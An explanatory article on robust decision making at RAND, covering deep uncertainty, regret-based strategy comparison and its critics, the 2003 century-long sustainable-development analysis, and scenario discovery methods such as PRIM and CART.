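# Robust decision making and exploratory modelling at RAND

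## Planning without a reliable forecast before 2003

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing policies when nobody can supply a trustworthy forecast, or probabilities that everyone involved would accept. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research institute, developed it from the early 1990s and first applied it in full to a long-range problem in 2003. People propose a strategy, and a computer runs a model of the problem under thousands of different sets of assumptions to find those under which the strategy does badly. The people then revise the strategy and test it again. They are looking for a robust strategy, one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many futures and several value systems. A future here is one complete set of assumptions about everything the decision maker does not control.

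RDM belongs to a family of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Its advocates claim that planners facing deep uncertainty do better to seek a robust policy than one that is optimal for a best estimate. This claim rests on ideas about uncertainty, computer models and regret that were mostly in place before 2003, and some of the objections to it are even older.

### What makes uncertainty deep

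*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities of its main variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The condition about values differs from the other two because more evidence may not resolve it. Two people who accept the same forecast of a dam's effects may still disagree about whether cheaper electricity is worth a flooded valley.

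The definition is the authors' own, but they acknowledge older sources. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, using "uncertainty" for unknowns that numerical probabilities describe poorly. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people facing such unknowns may make choices that are inconsistent with any set of probabilities. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. The phrase "deep uncertainty" comes from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the situation facing climate policymakers.

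Knight and Ellsberg wrote about probabilities. The conditions concerning models and values extend the idea to disputes among several parties, where RDM is mainly used. Later definitions are broader still. The one quoted in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* adds disagreement over the system's boundaries, as well as decisions that people make over time as the system responds to them.

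### Best estimates and where they break down

In standard decision analysis, the analyst builds a model that links each available action to its consequences, assigns probabilities to the uncertain inputs (often by questioning experts), and runs the model to see how likely each outcome is. The analyst also gives each outcome a value, or utility, and recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value weighted by likelihood. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and accept that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold. They trace some of its practices to the 1950s, when computing power was scarce and analysts reduced the amount of calculation by using a few best estimates of the future.

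One of their two complaints is deadlock. People who must decide together have to agree on the assumptions before they can learn anything from the analysis. Since they know which assumptions favour which policies, each side has a motive to choose the probabilities that suit it. In climate policy, for example, scientists might agree on a distribution for a physical quantity such as climate sensitivity that would persuade any reasonable party, but nobody can do the same for the chance that new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper.

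The other complaint is that plans tuned to an expected future fail when something else happens. The record of long-range forecasting gives this some support. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the results of a Delphi exercise, a RAND technique in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing everyone else's. Seven of the panel's eight projections for 2000 did not come about as the panel had conceived them. The experts expected, among other things, a universal language, regional weather control and mines on the Moon.

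The charge of brittleness is weaker than the charge of deadlock. Lempert and colleagues write as though the recommendations of decision analysis hold only if every assumption about the future proves correct. That is fair for a planner who relies on a single forecast. But an analyst who assigns probabilities to many futures already has a reason to hedge, since a policy that fails badly in a fairly likely future has a lower average outcome. The objection to that analyst's approach has to be about the probabilities themselves. There may be no good grounds for them, and, as Lempert and colleagues point out, experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised.

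### Models that predict and models that explore

Steven Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, encountered the same difficulty in military simulation. His note for the US Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), describes an imaginary combat model whose builders included everything that might matter. The model has several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its owners can run only a few cases, and nobody can explain its results. The project eventually fails because the model is too unwieldy, and work on a successor begins immediately.

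He did not think size alone was the problem. Very large models of airflow and nuclear explosions had been great successes, some of them written with fairly primitive tools. Engineers could check those models' predictions by experiment, but nobody can fight a third world war repeatedly to test a combat model. Without such tests, modellers tend to judge a model by its level of detail, which gives only an illusion of realism.

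Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) gave the distinction between consolidative and exploratory modelling its lasting form. A consolidative model combines the known facts into a single package, which the analyst uses as a stand-in for the real system. Exploratory modelling is for cases where the known facts are not enough to do this. The analyst guesses at the missing details, runs the model to see how the world would behave if those guesses were right, and then repeats the process with other guesses. The analyst treats each run as an experiment on one set of assumptions rather than as a prediction.

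An analyst might still reach a policy conclusion by showing that one option avoids the worst outcomes under every set of assumptions tried, or that a rival option loses even under the assumptions most favourable to it. Bankes saw the product of such a study as an argument that people can inspect, with model runs as some of its steps. He compared the computer to a blackboard, since nobody is persuaded by an argument just because it was written on one.

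Exploratory modelling differs partly in coverage from ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst takes a best-estimate case and varies the inputs to see how far the answer moves. Suppose a model has ten uncertain inputs, each of which can be low, middling or high. Moving them one at a time away from the middle takes 21 runs, including the base case, while the full set of combinations takes 59,049. The 21 runs never test two bad assumptions together. That would matter little if the model behaved smoothly, but in a complicated non-linear model a small change in one input can move the output into a quite different range, so Bankes distrusted the custom of running only a handful of variations. An exploratory study also varies the structure of the model, or uses several models, and treats no case as the best estimate. Its main result is the range of outcomes, which a predictive modeller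 would use as a check on the best-estimate result.

Analysts cannot run every combination for a model of any size, so they must choose which runs to make. The 2003 book uses the word "ensemble" for a large, deliberately varied set of runs against which analysts test strategies. (It also uses "scenario" for one future combined with one strategy, though this usage later changed.) A future belongs in the ensemble if it is plausible, which for Lempert and colleagues means that no currently available information refutes it. That information may be a physical or economic law, such as the conservation of matter, or a judgement, such as the view that economic growth is unlikely to average more than four per cent a year over a century. When in doubt, they would include the future. Including an impossible future does little harm, because analysts can remove it later if the argument depends on it, but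 a future they leave out may be the one that occurs.

If an argument holds for every member of an ensemble, and the ensemble contains something close enough to the real future, the argument will hold in reality. Much depends on the second condition, because an ensemble contains only futures that the model can generate, and the authors concede that no accepted standard exists for judging whether a model built for this purpose is good enough. Judgments of plausibility also partly replace probabilities. Excluding growth above four per cent gives it no weight, so people who would fight over a probability may fight over the boundary as well. They have less to fight about, though, since they need to agree only on what to include.

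The method also allows probabilities. Lempert and colleagues suggest introducing them only after the analysis has narrowed the uncertainties to a few, and then asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

### How the method came together

Lempert and Popper date the beginnings of RDM to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on problems that included climate change and eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. In both cases the past gave little guidance and the system might never settle into equilibrium. Bankes, meanwhile, wanted to know how an imperfect model could inform decisions about the next war when its builders had only earlier wars to learn from. His exploratory modelling gave policy analysts a way to use models whose predictions they did not believe, but it lacked a rule for comparing strategies and an account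 of what a good strategy would look like under such conditions.

Part of that account came from a colleague, James Dewar, whose work Lempert and colleagues name as a key inspiration. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure that grew out of an Army exercise looking up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extrapolating trends into a likely future world, but by the end of the Cold War no single future looked likely. Dewar's group started instead from the existing plan. In their procedure, planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and keep those whose failure would force a significant change. They then ask which of these a plausible event could break within the planning period.

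Planners prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for the vulnerable assumptions. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is becoming more or less secure. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, or to hasten its failure if failure would be welcome. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. To find one, planners must replan as though it had already failed. Suppose a water utility plans a new treatment plant on the assumption that demand will grow slowly. A signpost would be new connections exceeding a stated number per year. The utility could raise charges for heavy users as a shaping action, and buy adjoining land for a later extension as a hedging action.

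A plan with these parts is already close to what RDM calls an adaptive strategy, one that states in advance how it will change when specified information arrives. But Assumption-Based Planning relied on people to think of how a plan might fail, and Dewar and colleagues presented it more as a tool for improving existing plans than for making new ones. They wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. RDM used a computer to search for the conditions under which a plan would fail, but people still had to decide what counted as failure.

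### Regret, and the trouble with minimising it

The answer in 2003 was regret: how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there. For strategy *j*, future *f* and a value system *m*,

Regretₘ(*j*, *f*) = (the highest Performanceₘ(*j*′, *f*) among all available strategies *j*′) − Performanceₘ(*j*, *f*)

A robust strategy, in the book's quantitative sense, has small regret over a wide range of futures and under several value systems. The formula for regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In the revised edition of his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls the quantity "loss" because he found "regret" too emotionally charged and likely to suggest that the person must find out what he has missed.

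The water utility example shows how this works, using invented figures. Demand may turn out low, middling or high, and the utility can build a small, medium or large plant, or build in stages as demand becomes clear. Each cell in the table gives a plan's performance, with its regret in brackets.

| Strategy | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 (0) | 5 (4) | 0 (10) | 10 |
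| Medium | 6 (4) | 9 (0) | 2 (8) | 8 |
| Large | 2 (8) | 5 (4) | 10 (0) | 8 |
| Staged | 8 (2) | 8 (1) | 8 (2) | 2 |

A planner who assumes the middle future will occur chooses Medium. One who follows the minimax regret rule, which picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, chooses Staged. Staged is not the best choice in any single future, so a planner who optimized for one forecast would never choose it.

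An analyst who averages over the futures can also arrive at Staged. If low and high demand are equally likely and the middle future has probability *p*, Medium has an expected performance of 4 + 5*p*, while Staged scores 8 in every future. Medium is better only when *p* exceeds 0.8. People who put the middle future at 30 per cent and people who put it at 70 per cent can therefore agree on Staged without settling their argument, and expected utility and minimax regret both rank Staged first. The two criteria differ only for someone more than 80 per cent confident in the middle future, and if that confidence is well founded, Medium is the better choice.

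An engineer now proposes a fifth option, a plant that performs very well under high demand but is useless otherwise. It scores 0, 0 and 19. The best performance under high demand rises from 10 to 19, which adds 9 to the regret of every other strategy in that future. The largest regrets are now 19 for Small, 17 for Medium, 9 for Large, 11 for Staged and 10 for the new plant. The minimax choice moves from Staged to Large, even though neither has changed and nobody is going to build the fifth plant.

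Lempert and colleagues also offer a relative version, which divides regret by the best performance attainable in that future. Here it would keep Staged ahead, at about 0.58 against 0.8 for Large. The problem remains, because a fifth option scoring 50 instead of 19 under high demand would again change the choice to Large.

Savage credited this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and illustrated it with a customer who switches his order from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher has geese. He agreed that this is absurd as a way of identifying the best act, but thought it less strange in a committee, where news of a further option may well shift the compromise. He defended the rule only as a rule of thumb for cases where people's probabilities are too vague to use, and said he knew of nobody who claimed that it picks the best act. He found it persuasive when the chosen act's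 largest possible regret is small compared with what the rival acts put at risk. The utility's original choice meets that test, with a maximum regret of 2 against 8 or 10 for its rivals. Once the fifth option is added, the lowest maximum regret is 9, with rivals at 10 and 11, so the rule has lost most of its appeal by Savage's own standard.

Savage had other reservations about the rule. Someone following it would toss a coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet that American cars would have given up the internal combustion engine by 1970, although anyone sensible in 1954 would have bet against it. When a group uses the rule to settle differences of opinion, a view held by one member counts as much as a view held by all the others, so Savage called the group version "flagrantly undemocratic". Members can also gain by lying about what they believe. By the preface of 1971, he was listing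 minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

Comparing worst outcomes instead of regrets would remove the dependence on the menu. Staged has the best worst case, 8, with or without the fifth option. But Savage thought this rule untenable, because someone following it would throw away a possibly defective ladder however many tests suggested it was sound, since buying a new one is always better than falling. He also thought the difficulty went deeper than the choice of rule. Anyone who wants a consistent ranking of acts that does not change with the menu, and who accepts that an act is preferable outright if it is preferable whether or not some event occurs, ends up in effect with personal probabilities. A planner who declines to use probabilities therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements.

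Lempert and colleagues knew these objections and list several in a note. They reply that they use regret only to guide an interactive search, in which a group looks for strategies that do well under its members' different expectations and values. They then describe the futures and values for which the chosen strategy does poorly, so that the people who must decide can judge whether to accept the risk. They did this for Safety Valve, the strategy that came out of their 2003 analysis, and scenario discovery later made such descriptions a statistical procedure. They also do not recommend robustness to everyone. An entrepreneur willing to risk much for great wealth may reasonably care most about the few futures that offer huge gains, and might well want the fifth plant.

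This answers the complaint that the choice is mechanical, and it makes minority views and doubtful probabilities visible. Regret still depends on which strategies are compared. With four options, an analyst reporting where Staged fails would find nothing worth mentioning, but adding a fifth gives Staged a regret of 11 under high demand, although it still scores 8 there. That may be useful to know if the fifth option is a serious proposal. If it is not, the report describes a failure that exists only because someone added a row to the table, so the list of strategies needs as much scrutiny as the list of futures.

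## The 2003 analysis of sustainable development over a century

Lempert and colleagues tried out their method on the question of which policies, adopted soon after 2000, would give the world both strong economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. No forecast could settle this question. Some people expected a growing economy to hit physical limits and collapse, while others thought human ingenuity would remove any limit that began to constrain growth, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

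*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* follows four principles. Analysts should test strategies against a large, varied set of possible futures, prefer robust strategies to optimal ones, and make them adaptive, since people decades from now will make their own choices. People and computers should also explore the futures together, in repeated rounds. The book describes several failed strategies because each failure suggested the next proposal.

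### The checklist and the model

To organise the problem, the team used a checklist called XLRM.

| Letter | Meaning | In the 2003 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the decision makers' control | Economic growth, decoupling, the cost of policy, the resilience of the environment, birth and death rates, the values and abilities of future decision makers |
| L | Policy levers | A pollution tax that speeds up decoupling; later, milestones and a rule for relaxing them |
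| R | Relationships in the model | The equations of a modified version of a model called Wonderland |
| M | Measures of success | Four indices of human welfare |

Decoupling is the fall in pollution per unit of economic output, as technology and habits change. Wonderland is a small model of the economy, population and environment, which Lempert and colleagues adapted from a 1998 paper by Ric Herbert and Gareth Leeves. They split its single world into a rich North (the members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries) and a poor South (everyone else). In each region,

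pollution = population × output per person × pollution per unit of output.

Total pollution rises with economic growth and falls with decoupling, the decline in pollution per unit of output. If the population is steady, output per person grows by 2 per cent a year and decoupling runs at 1 per cent a year, pollution doubles in about 70 years.

The model's standard setting for how much pollution a region can sustain is also twice the current level. Above the sustainable level, the environment's "carrying capacity" falls, slowly at first and then fast, which can slow the economy and raise death rates. Today's decision makers do not know what that level is when they choose a policy. Their policy stays in force until their successors notice a fall in carrying capacity and choose again, with full knowledge of their situation. The successors can speed up decoupling, or pay to make the economy less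 dependent on nature and let the environment decline.

People will disagree about whether a rich world with a ruined environment is a success, so the team scored each run in four ways. Their "quasi-HDI", modelled on the United Nations' Human Development Index, combines growth in output per person with gains in longevity. Their "green HDI" adds changes in carrying capacity. They calculated both for the North alone and for the whole world, with the South given 80 per cent of the weight in the world scores.

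Each score is an average annual rate of improvement, discounted at 2 per cent a year so that earlier changes count for more. On the world quasi-HDI, the twentieth century scores 2.1 per cent and its second half 3.0 per cent, while the 1930s and 1940s, decades of depression and world war, score less than 1 per cent. A regret of one percentage point is therefore large, roughly the difference between the actual twentieth century and a century that improved as slowly as those two decades.

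### Three rounds of proposals

At first the only lever was a tax that speeds up decoupling by a fixed amount. The tax could add 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points to the decoupling rate in each of the two regions, which gives 16 strategies. The team began with Slight Speed-Up, which adds one point in both regions, and tested it against 121 combinations of economic growth (0 to 4 per cent a year) and decoupling (−1 to 5 per cent), with everything else at its standard setting.

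Slight Speed-Up had little or no regret on the North quasi-HDI in almost all of these futures, but its regret on the world green HDI was overwhelming where growth outpaced decoupling. Crash Effort, a much stronger policy that adds two points in the North and four in the South, worked in many of those futures but imposed needless costs where pollution would have fallen anyway. The team then searched the full range of uncertain inputs by computer and found futures in which each of the 16 strategies failed badly on at least one measure.

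This round also supports the case for using many futures. The Global Scenario Group, an environmental research team, had used three families of scenarios, one of them a descent into social breakdown, to argue that the world needed a deep change in values. When Lempert and colleagues reproduced one scenario from each family in Wonderland, Slight Speed-Up did well in all three on all four measures, and even averted the breakdown. Anyone who had tested only those three futures would have called it robust, but it could still fail in the breakdown scenario under slightly different assumptions.

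A fixed policy does too little in some futures and too much in others, so the team next tried milestones. Their No Increase strategy requires decoupling to match growth in output per person by 2010, which stops pollution per person from rising. Policymakers adjust the tax to meet this milestone, which costs nothing where decoupling is already fast enough. The strategy looked robust on the same charts of growth and decoupling. To find its worst case, the team started from 500 random sets of inputs and had a program change each set step by step to increase the strategy's regret.

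In the worst case they found, the South could have grown by about 7.5 per cent a year, and the environment could have absorbed many times the current pollution. But cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times the historic level (the appendix gives a figure nearer seven), and enforcing the milestone made the Southern economy collapse. No Increase scored −7 per cent on the world green HDI, while a strategy with a milestone only for the North scored 6 per cent, so the regret was 13 points. Lempert and colleagues concede that this future is extreme, partly because policymakers keep enforcing the rule while output collapses. But if the other worst-case assumptions hold, a cost of about three times the historic level could be enough to make No Increase fail at a more ordinary rate of decoupling.

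The third proposal, Safety Valve, has the same milestones but relaxes them whenever the annual cost would pass 1 per cent of a region's GDP. The idea came from climate policy proposals for governments to sell unlimited pollution permits at a fixed maximum price. Safety Valve did about as well as No Increase over most of the chart, and much better where growth was high and decoupling slow.

Safety Valve also does badly in its worst case, where cutting pollution costs five times the standard setting in the North and eight times in the South. The cost limit then keeps the policy weak, pollution grows, and waves of epidemics devastate the Southern population. Safety Valve scores −10 per cent on the world green HDI, against −2 per cent for the best strategy available, a regret of 8 points.

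Part of this result comes from a flaw in the model. The preferences of the future Southern decision makers do not include human health, and each fall in population also reduces pollution, so they do nothing to stop the decline. Lempert and colleagues say that participants in a real study might discard this future or rewrite the code that produced it. Participants might also ask for other levers, such as public health programmes, since even the best strategy has a dismal outcome. But the team warn against ignoring such cases, because perverse things sometimes happen.

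### How likely failure would have to be

The team asked how likely the strategy's failures would have to be before someone should abandon it, rather than revising it again. They drew 5,000 futures by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample evenly over the range of every uncertain input. They discarded more than half because they considered the populations in 2050 implausible. Safety Valve had a regret above 2 points in 51 of the remaining 2,278.

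The strategy with the lowest average regret in those 51 futures was M12. It allows growth to outpace decoupling by one percentage point in the North and two in the South, and enforces those limits whatever they cost. To compare it with Safety Valve, the team calculated the expected regret of each strategy *j*:

Expected regret of *j* = (*N*₁*A*₁ + φ*N*₂*A*₂) ÷ (*N*₁ + φ*N*₂)

Here *N*₁ is the number of futures in which Safety Valve does well (2,227), and *N*₂ is the number in which it fails (51). *A*₁ and *A*₂ are strategy *j*'s average regrets in those two groups. The last term, φ, is the ratio of the probability of any one failing future to that of any one of the others. If φ is 1, all 2,278 futures are equally likely.

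M12 becomes the better choice only when φ reaches nearly 10. Lempert and colleagues conclude that decision makers should keep Safety Valve unless they think each failing future is about ten times as likely as any other.

That condition looks less demanding when expressed as a total probability. If φ is 10, the 51 failing futures carry as much weight as 510 ordinary ones. The total weight is then 2,227 + 510 = 2,737, and the chance of failure is 510/2,737, or about 19 per cent. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of such a failure should prefer M12, and that is not an outlandish belief about a century of economic growth and environmental stress.

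The total is also a more stable figure than the factor of ten. Setting the two expected regrets equal and rearranging gives

φ*N*₂ ÷ *N*₁ = (M12's extra regret where Safety Valve does well) ÷ (Safety Valve's extra regret where it fails).

The left side is the overall odds of failure, about 0.23 at the crossover, and the right side contains only average regrets. If the sample had held twice as many failing futures with the same averages, φ would have fallen to about 5, but the total chance of failure needed to justify switching would still have been 19 per cent. The team note that analysts may deliberately draw more futures from the regions where a strategy fails. Doing so would change φ even if nobody had learned anything new about the world.

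The team repeated the exercise, adding an unexpected technological advance that speeds up decoupling at some point in the century. Safety Valve now failed in 61 of 2,264 futures. The best alternative had no milestone for the South and a loose one for the North. It became the better choice once each failing future was about five times as likely as each of the others. By the same arithmetic, the threshold is 305/2,508, or about 12 per cent.

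Both percentages are upper limits. The team chose each rival because it did best in the failing futures alone. Another strategy might do slightly worse there but better in the other futures, and therefore outperform Safety Valve at a lower probability.

### Probabilities hidden in the sample

Lempert and colleagues describe their procedure as consistent with Bayesian theory but "inverting Bayesian practice", because it introduces probabilities at the end instead of the beginning. Its comparison of strategies agrees with conventional decision analysis. On any one measure, the best attainable score in each future does not depend on which strategy is being examined, so ranking strategies by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by average performance. A decision analyst who gave all 2,278 futures equal probability would also prefer Safety Valve to M12.

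The equation still requires probabilities for the futures within each group. The team weighted all futures equally within the failing group and within the non-failing group. If the most damaging of the 51 failures are also the most plausible, Safety Valve's average regret in the failing group rises and the threshold falls.

How often each strategy appears to fail also depends on the ranges sampled. Where data were not readily available, the team took standard values from Herbert and Leeves and, as they acknowledge, chose the high and low values arbitrarily. The cost of speeding up decoupling runs from zero to ten times its standard setting, so an even spread puts nine draws in ten above that setting. This favours a strategy that limits costs, such as Safety Valve, over one that does not. Sustainable pollution runs from zero to ten times the current level, with a standard setting of two, so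 in four draws in five the environment can absorb more pollution than in the standard case. That also helps Safety Valve. Other ranges work against it. For example, nine draws in ten make death rates more sensitive to environmental damage than the standard setting does. The ranges alone do not show which effect is larger.

*The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* (2019) reports the same difficulty in water planning. The measured sensitivities changed when researchers repeated their analyses with five ways of choosing the futures, varying the ranges of the inputs and the correlations between them.

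Even the judgement that Safety Valve is the most robust option involves counting futures. In a comparison over 5,000 sampled points, it had lower regret than the milestone strategies in most futures, but No Increase had the lowest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule favours No Increase. Preferring Safety Valve because it does better in most futures means treating the number of sampled futures as a guide to importance, and Lempert and colleagues state that the comparison assumes all futures are equally important. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this worry more generally in *Tough enough?*, where they ask whether the advice to choose robust strategies is plausible only because it implicitly appeals to probabilities.

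The 2003 team answers that analysts can test other weights by using several probability distributions within each group, or by giving different odds to different kinds of failure. The team also thinks citizens and their representatives should make the final judgement about likelihood, since no science can supply it. The analysis is meant to reduce a long list of uncertain inputs to a few bets that people can argue about.

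The published threshold is a good answer to the charge of deadlock, because the parties can discuss one number instead of dozens of distributions. It is a weaker answer to the charge that probabilities remain, because it rests on a single set of ranges and equal weights. The comparison also gives little support to the claim that robustness is a better aim than the highest expected performance. Safety Valve's advantage comes from its rule for changing course when costs rise, and a conventional analyst could have preferred it for the same reason.

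The team also measured which uncertain inputs accounted for most of the variation in each strategy's regret. For No Increase and the other milestone strategies, the main inputs were economic, such as growth rates and the cost of cutting pollution. Safety Valve's regret depended more on the fragility of the environment and on the values and abilities of future decision makers. People who trust their descendants to notice damage and respond to it therefore have more reason to choose Safety Valve.

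### What the model leaves out

The method depends on an ensemble that contains something close to the real future, so the team needed a model that could produce a wide range of outcomes. They considered International Futures, a far more detailed simulation covering 162 countries, but rejected it because its equations assume that markets will go on allocating resources effectively. It could not produce the institutional breakdown that some environmentalists feared, so the team could not use it to test whether a policy would prevent one. They chose Wonderland instead because its range of outcomes was much wider.

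Wonderland is still a crude model. It omits education and migration, has only two regions, and ignores how one region's policy might influence the other's. Every strategy in the study works through a pollution tax. Lempert and colleagues judged that the model generated enough variety to challenge the strategies but left out some crucial aspects of the problem.

To look for futures outside the ensemble, the team asked a panel of RAND colleagues, standing in for the real parties to the debate, to suggest surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. Besides the technological advance, the panel proposed a global epidemic, which the team represented by doubling death rates between 2030 and 2050, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to people today. None of the three did much harm to Safety Valve's performance on the charts of growth and decoupling. The team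 add that the panel would undoubtedly have found more damaging surprises with more time, a better process or more extensive changes to the model. The test therefore shows only that Safety Valve survived three surprises in one simple model.

For these reasons the team presented the study as a demonstration of method and offered no policy recommendations on sustainable development. They kept the idea of a cost limit, however. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), an article in *Scientific American*, gave a safety valve as an example of how climate policy could secure emission cuts without letting them become too expensive.

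## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails, 2006 to 2019

The computer searches of 2003 found individual futures in which a strategy did badly. For the Safety Valve strategy, the results were one worst-case set of input values and a list of 51 failures from the larger sample. Lempert and colleagues also measured which uncertain inputs mattered most, but those measurements do not show which values of an input are dangerous, or in combination with which other conditions. To watch for trouble or hedge against it, decision makers need a general condition, such as "the plan fails when costs are high and growth is fast".

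Before 2006, analysts looked for the conditions under which a plan fails largely by eye. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes an early study that compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with technology subsidies, in 1,611 futures that differed in thirty inputs. The analysts picked the five inputs most strongly correlated with mid-century emissions and drew a chart for each of the ten possible pairs. This worked because all ten charts showed a similar pattern, in which the combined policy had lower regret except where markets adopted new technology smoothly or climate damage was low. Because each chart covered only two inputs, the method would not reveal a failure that needs three conditions at once.

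In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, Lempert, Groves and colleagues (2006) made searching for the conditions under which a plan fails a regular part of RDM. They returned to the problem of growth and pollution over the twenty-first century, proposed a strategy, identified the clusters of futures to which it was vulnerable, and weighed the tradeoffs of hedging against each cluster. Groves and Lempert (2007) applied the idea to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010) described it under the name scenario discovery.

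The word "scenario" came to mean a group of futures in which a strategy fails, described by a few simple conditions. Traditional scenario planners choose the driving forces that seem most important to them. In scenario discovery, the choice depends on the strategy, so two strategies for the same problem will usually have different scenarios.

By Lempert's 2019 chapter, scenario discovery was the third of five steps in RDM. The parties first frame the problem with the XLRM checklist, then run the proposed strategies through many futures. After scenario discovery, they compare the strategies, for instance with an odds threshold like the one used in 2003, and finally devise new ones to test. They may return to the framing after any step because of what they have learned.

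### How the search works

The most common tool for scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999 for other purposes. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant presented a version for policy analysts, with extra graphics and checks on how far to trust the results.

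The analyst first marks every model run as a failure or a success. With two uncertain inputs, each run is a point on a chart, and PRIM starts with a rectangle around all the points. With more inputs, the rectangle becomes a "box", defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input.

PRIM then tests the effect of cutting a thin slice, usually 5 or 10 per cent of the runs still in the box, from the low or high end of each input's range. With nine numerical inputs, there are 18 possible slices. PRIM removes the one that most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs, and repeats this until the box reaches a minimum size. A second stage, called pasting, tries adding slices back in case an earlier cut removed too much. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) describes both stages in a version of PRIM adapted to a statistical model of survival times.

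PRIM is "patient" because each cut removes only a thin slice of the data, so a bad early choice uses up little of it. But according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), very thin slices can lead PRIM to trim the ends of a range that should have stayed whole, which adds a meaningless condition.

Two measures describe how well a box fits the failures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

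density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Coverage and density are the same as recall and precision in machine learning, as *REDS* (2019) points out. PRIM returns the whole sequence of boxes, from the full input space down to the smallest. Density generally rises along the sequence as coverage falls, and the analyst has to choose where to stop.

### A worked example

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis in Bryant and Lempert's 2010 article with the original data. The model concerns energy from biomass (plant material) and has nine uncertain inputs. Of its 882 runs, 89 are cases of interest, here called failures. The table gives the main boxes, with the numbers of runs calculated from the tutorial's percentages.

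| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density | Inputs restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | 882 | 89 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| PRIM, smallest box | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 6 |
| PRIM, box 21 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Box 21 without the limit on cellulosic cost | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 3 |

Every run in the smallest box is a failure, but 44 of the 89 failures in the sample lie outside it. Someone who relied on the box as a warning would miss those 44 and would have to track six conditions at once to recognise the rest.

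Box 21 contains 22 more failures but also 20 false alarms. One of its four conditions, a limit on the cost of making fuel from cellulose, adds very little. Removing it changes the box from 67 failures in 87 runs to 68 in 95. If each run had a 68 in 95 chance of failing whatever the cellulosic cost, 87 runs would include 67 or more failures about 16 per cent of the time. Bryant and Lempert call this figure a quasi-p-value. The tutorial drops the condition because 16 per cent is too high to rule out luck.

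The three remaining conditions are easy to remember, and a planner can monitor all of them. The plan is at risk when biomass is scarce, the fallback price of biomass is high, and demand responds weakly to price. The looser box is better when failure would be a disaster, because coverage then matters more, but a denser box may be worth its extra conditions when the hedge is expensive and false alarms matter more.

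The software then searched the remaining 21 failures for a second box, but none met its threshold of 0.8, and the best candidate scored 0.35. (The tutorial labels this figure coverage, but 0.354 of 21 failures is not a whole number. The figure fits a density of 17 failures in 48 runs.) Nearly a quarter of the failures therefore have no simple description, but a complete account of the plan's weaknesses has to include them.

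The tutorial also applies Classification and Regression Trees (CART), a method that divides the entire input space into separate boxes. Its best single box restricts only two inputs, but its coverage of 0.61 and density of 0.64 are both lower than those of the three-input PRIM box. Adding CART's next-best box raises coverage to 0.83 and lowers density to 0.57.

### Where boxes mislead

PRIM can find patterns in noise. Analysts usually check for this by drawing new samples from the same runs, repeating the search and counting how often each input reappears. In the tutorial's ten repetitions, the three conditions in the final box reappeared every time, and three of the other inputs never did. This check can disagree with the quasi-p-value test, which rejected the limit on cellulosic cost even though that limit reappeared in nine of the ten repetitions.

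Kwakkel's *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* gives a less reassuring example with the same nine inputs. Every input reappeared in at least half of the repetitions, including some that the tutorial's check had ruled out. Analysts can guard against this by measuring coverage and density on runs that PRIM has not used, as *REDS* does.

PRIM may also miss the best box, because it chooses the most attractive slice at each step without considering the whole sequence. In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) compare it to a climber who always walks uphill and may end up on a minor peak. Their remedy is to combine boxes from many random samples. Kwakkel later treated coverage, density and the number of conditions as three separate goals and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the best trade-offs. The algorithm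 did slightly better than an improved use of PRIM that searches every combination of the important inputs and discards boxes with doubtful conditions, but the algorithm needed a great deal of computing.

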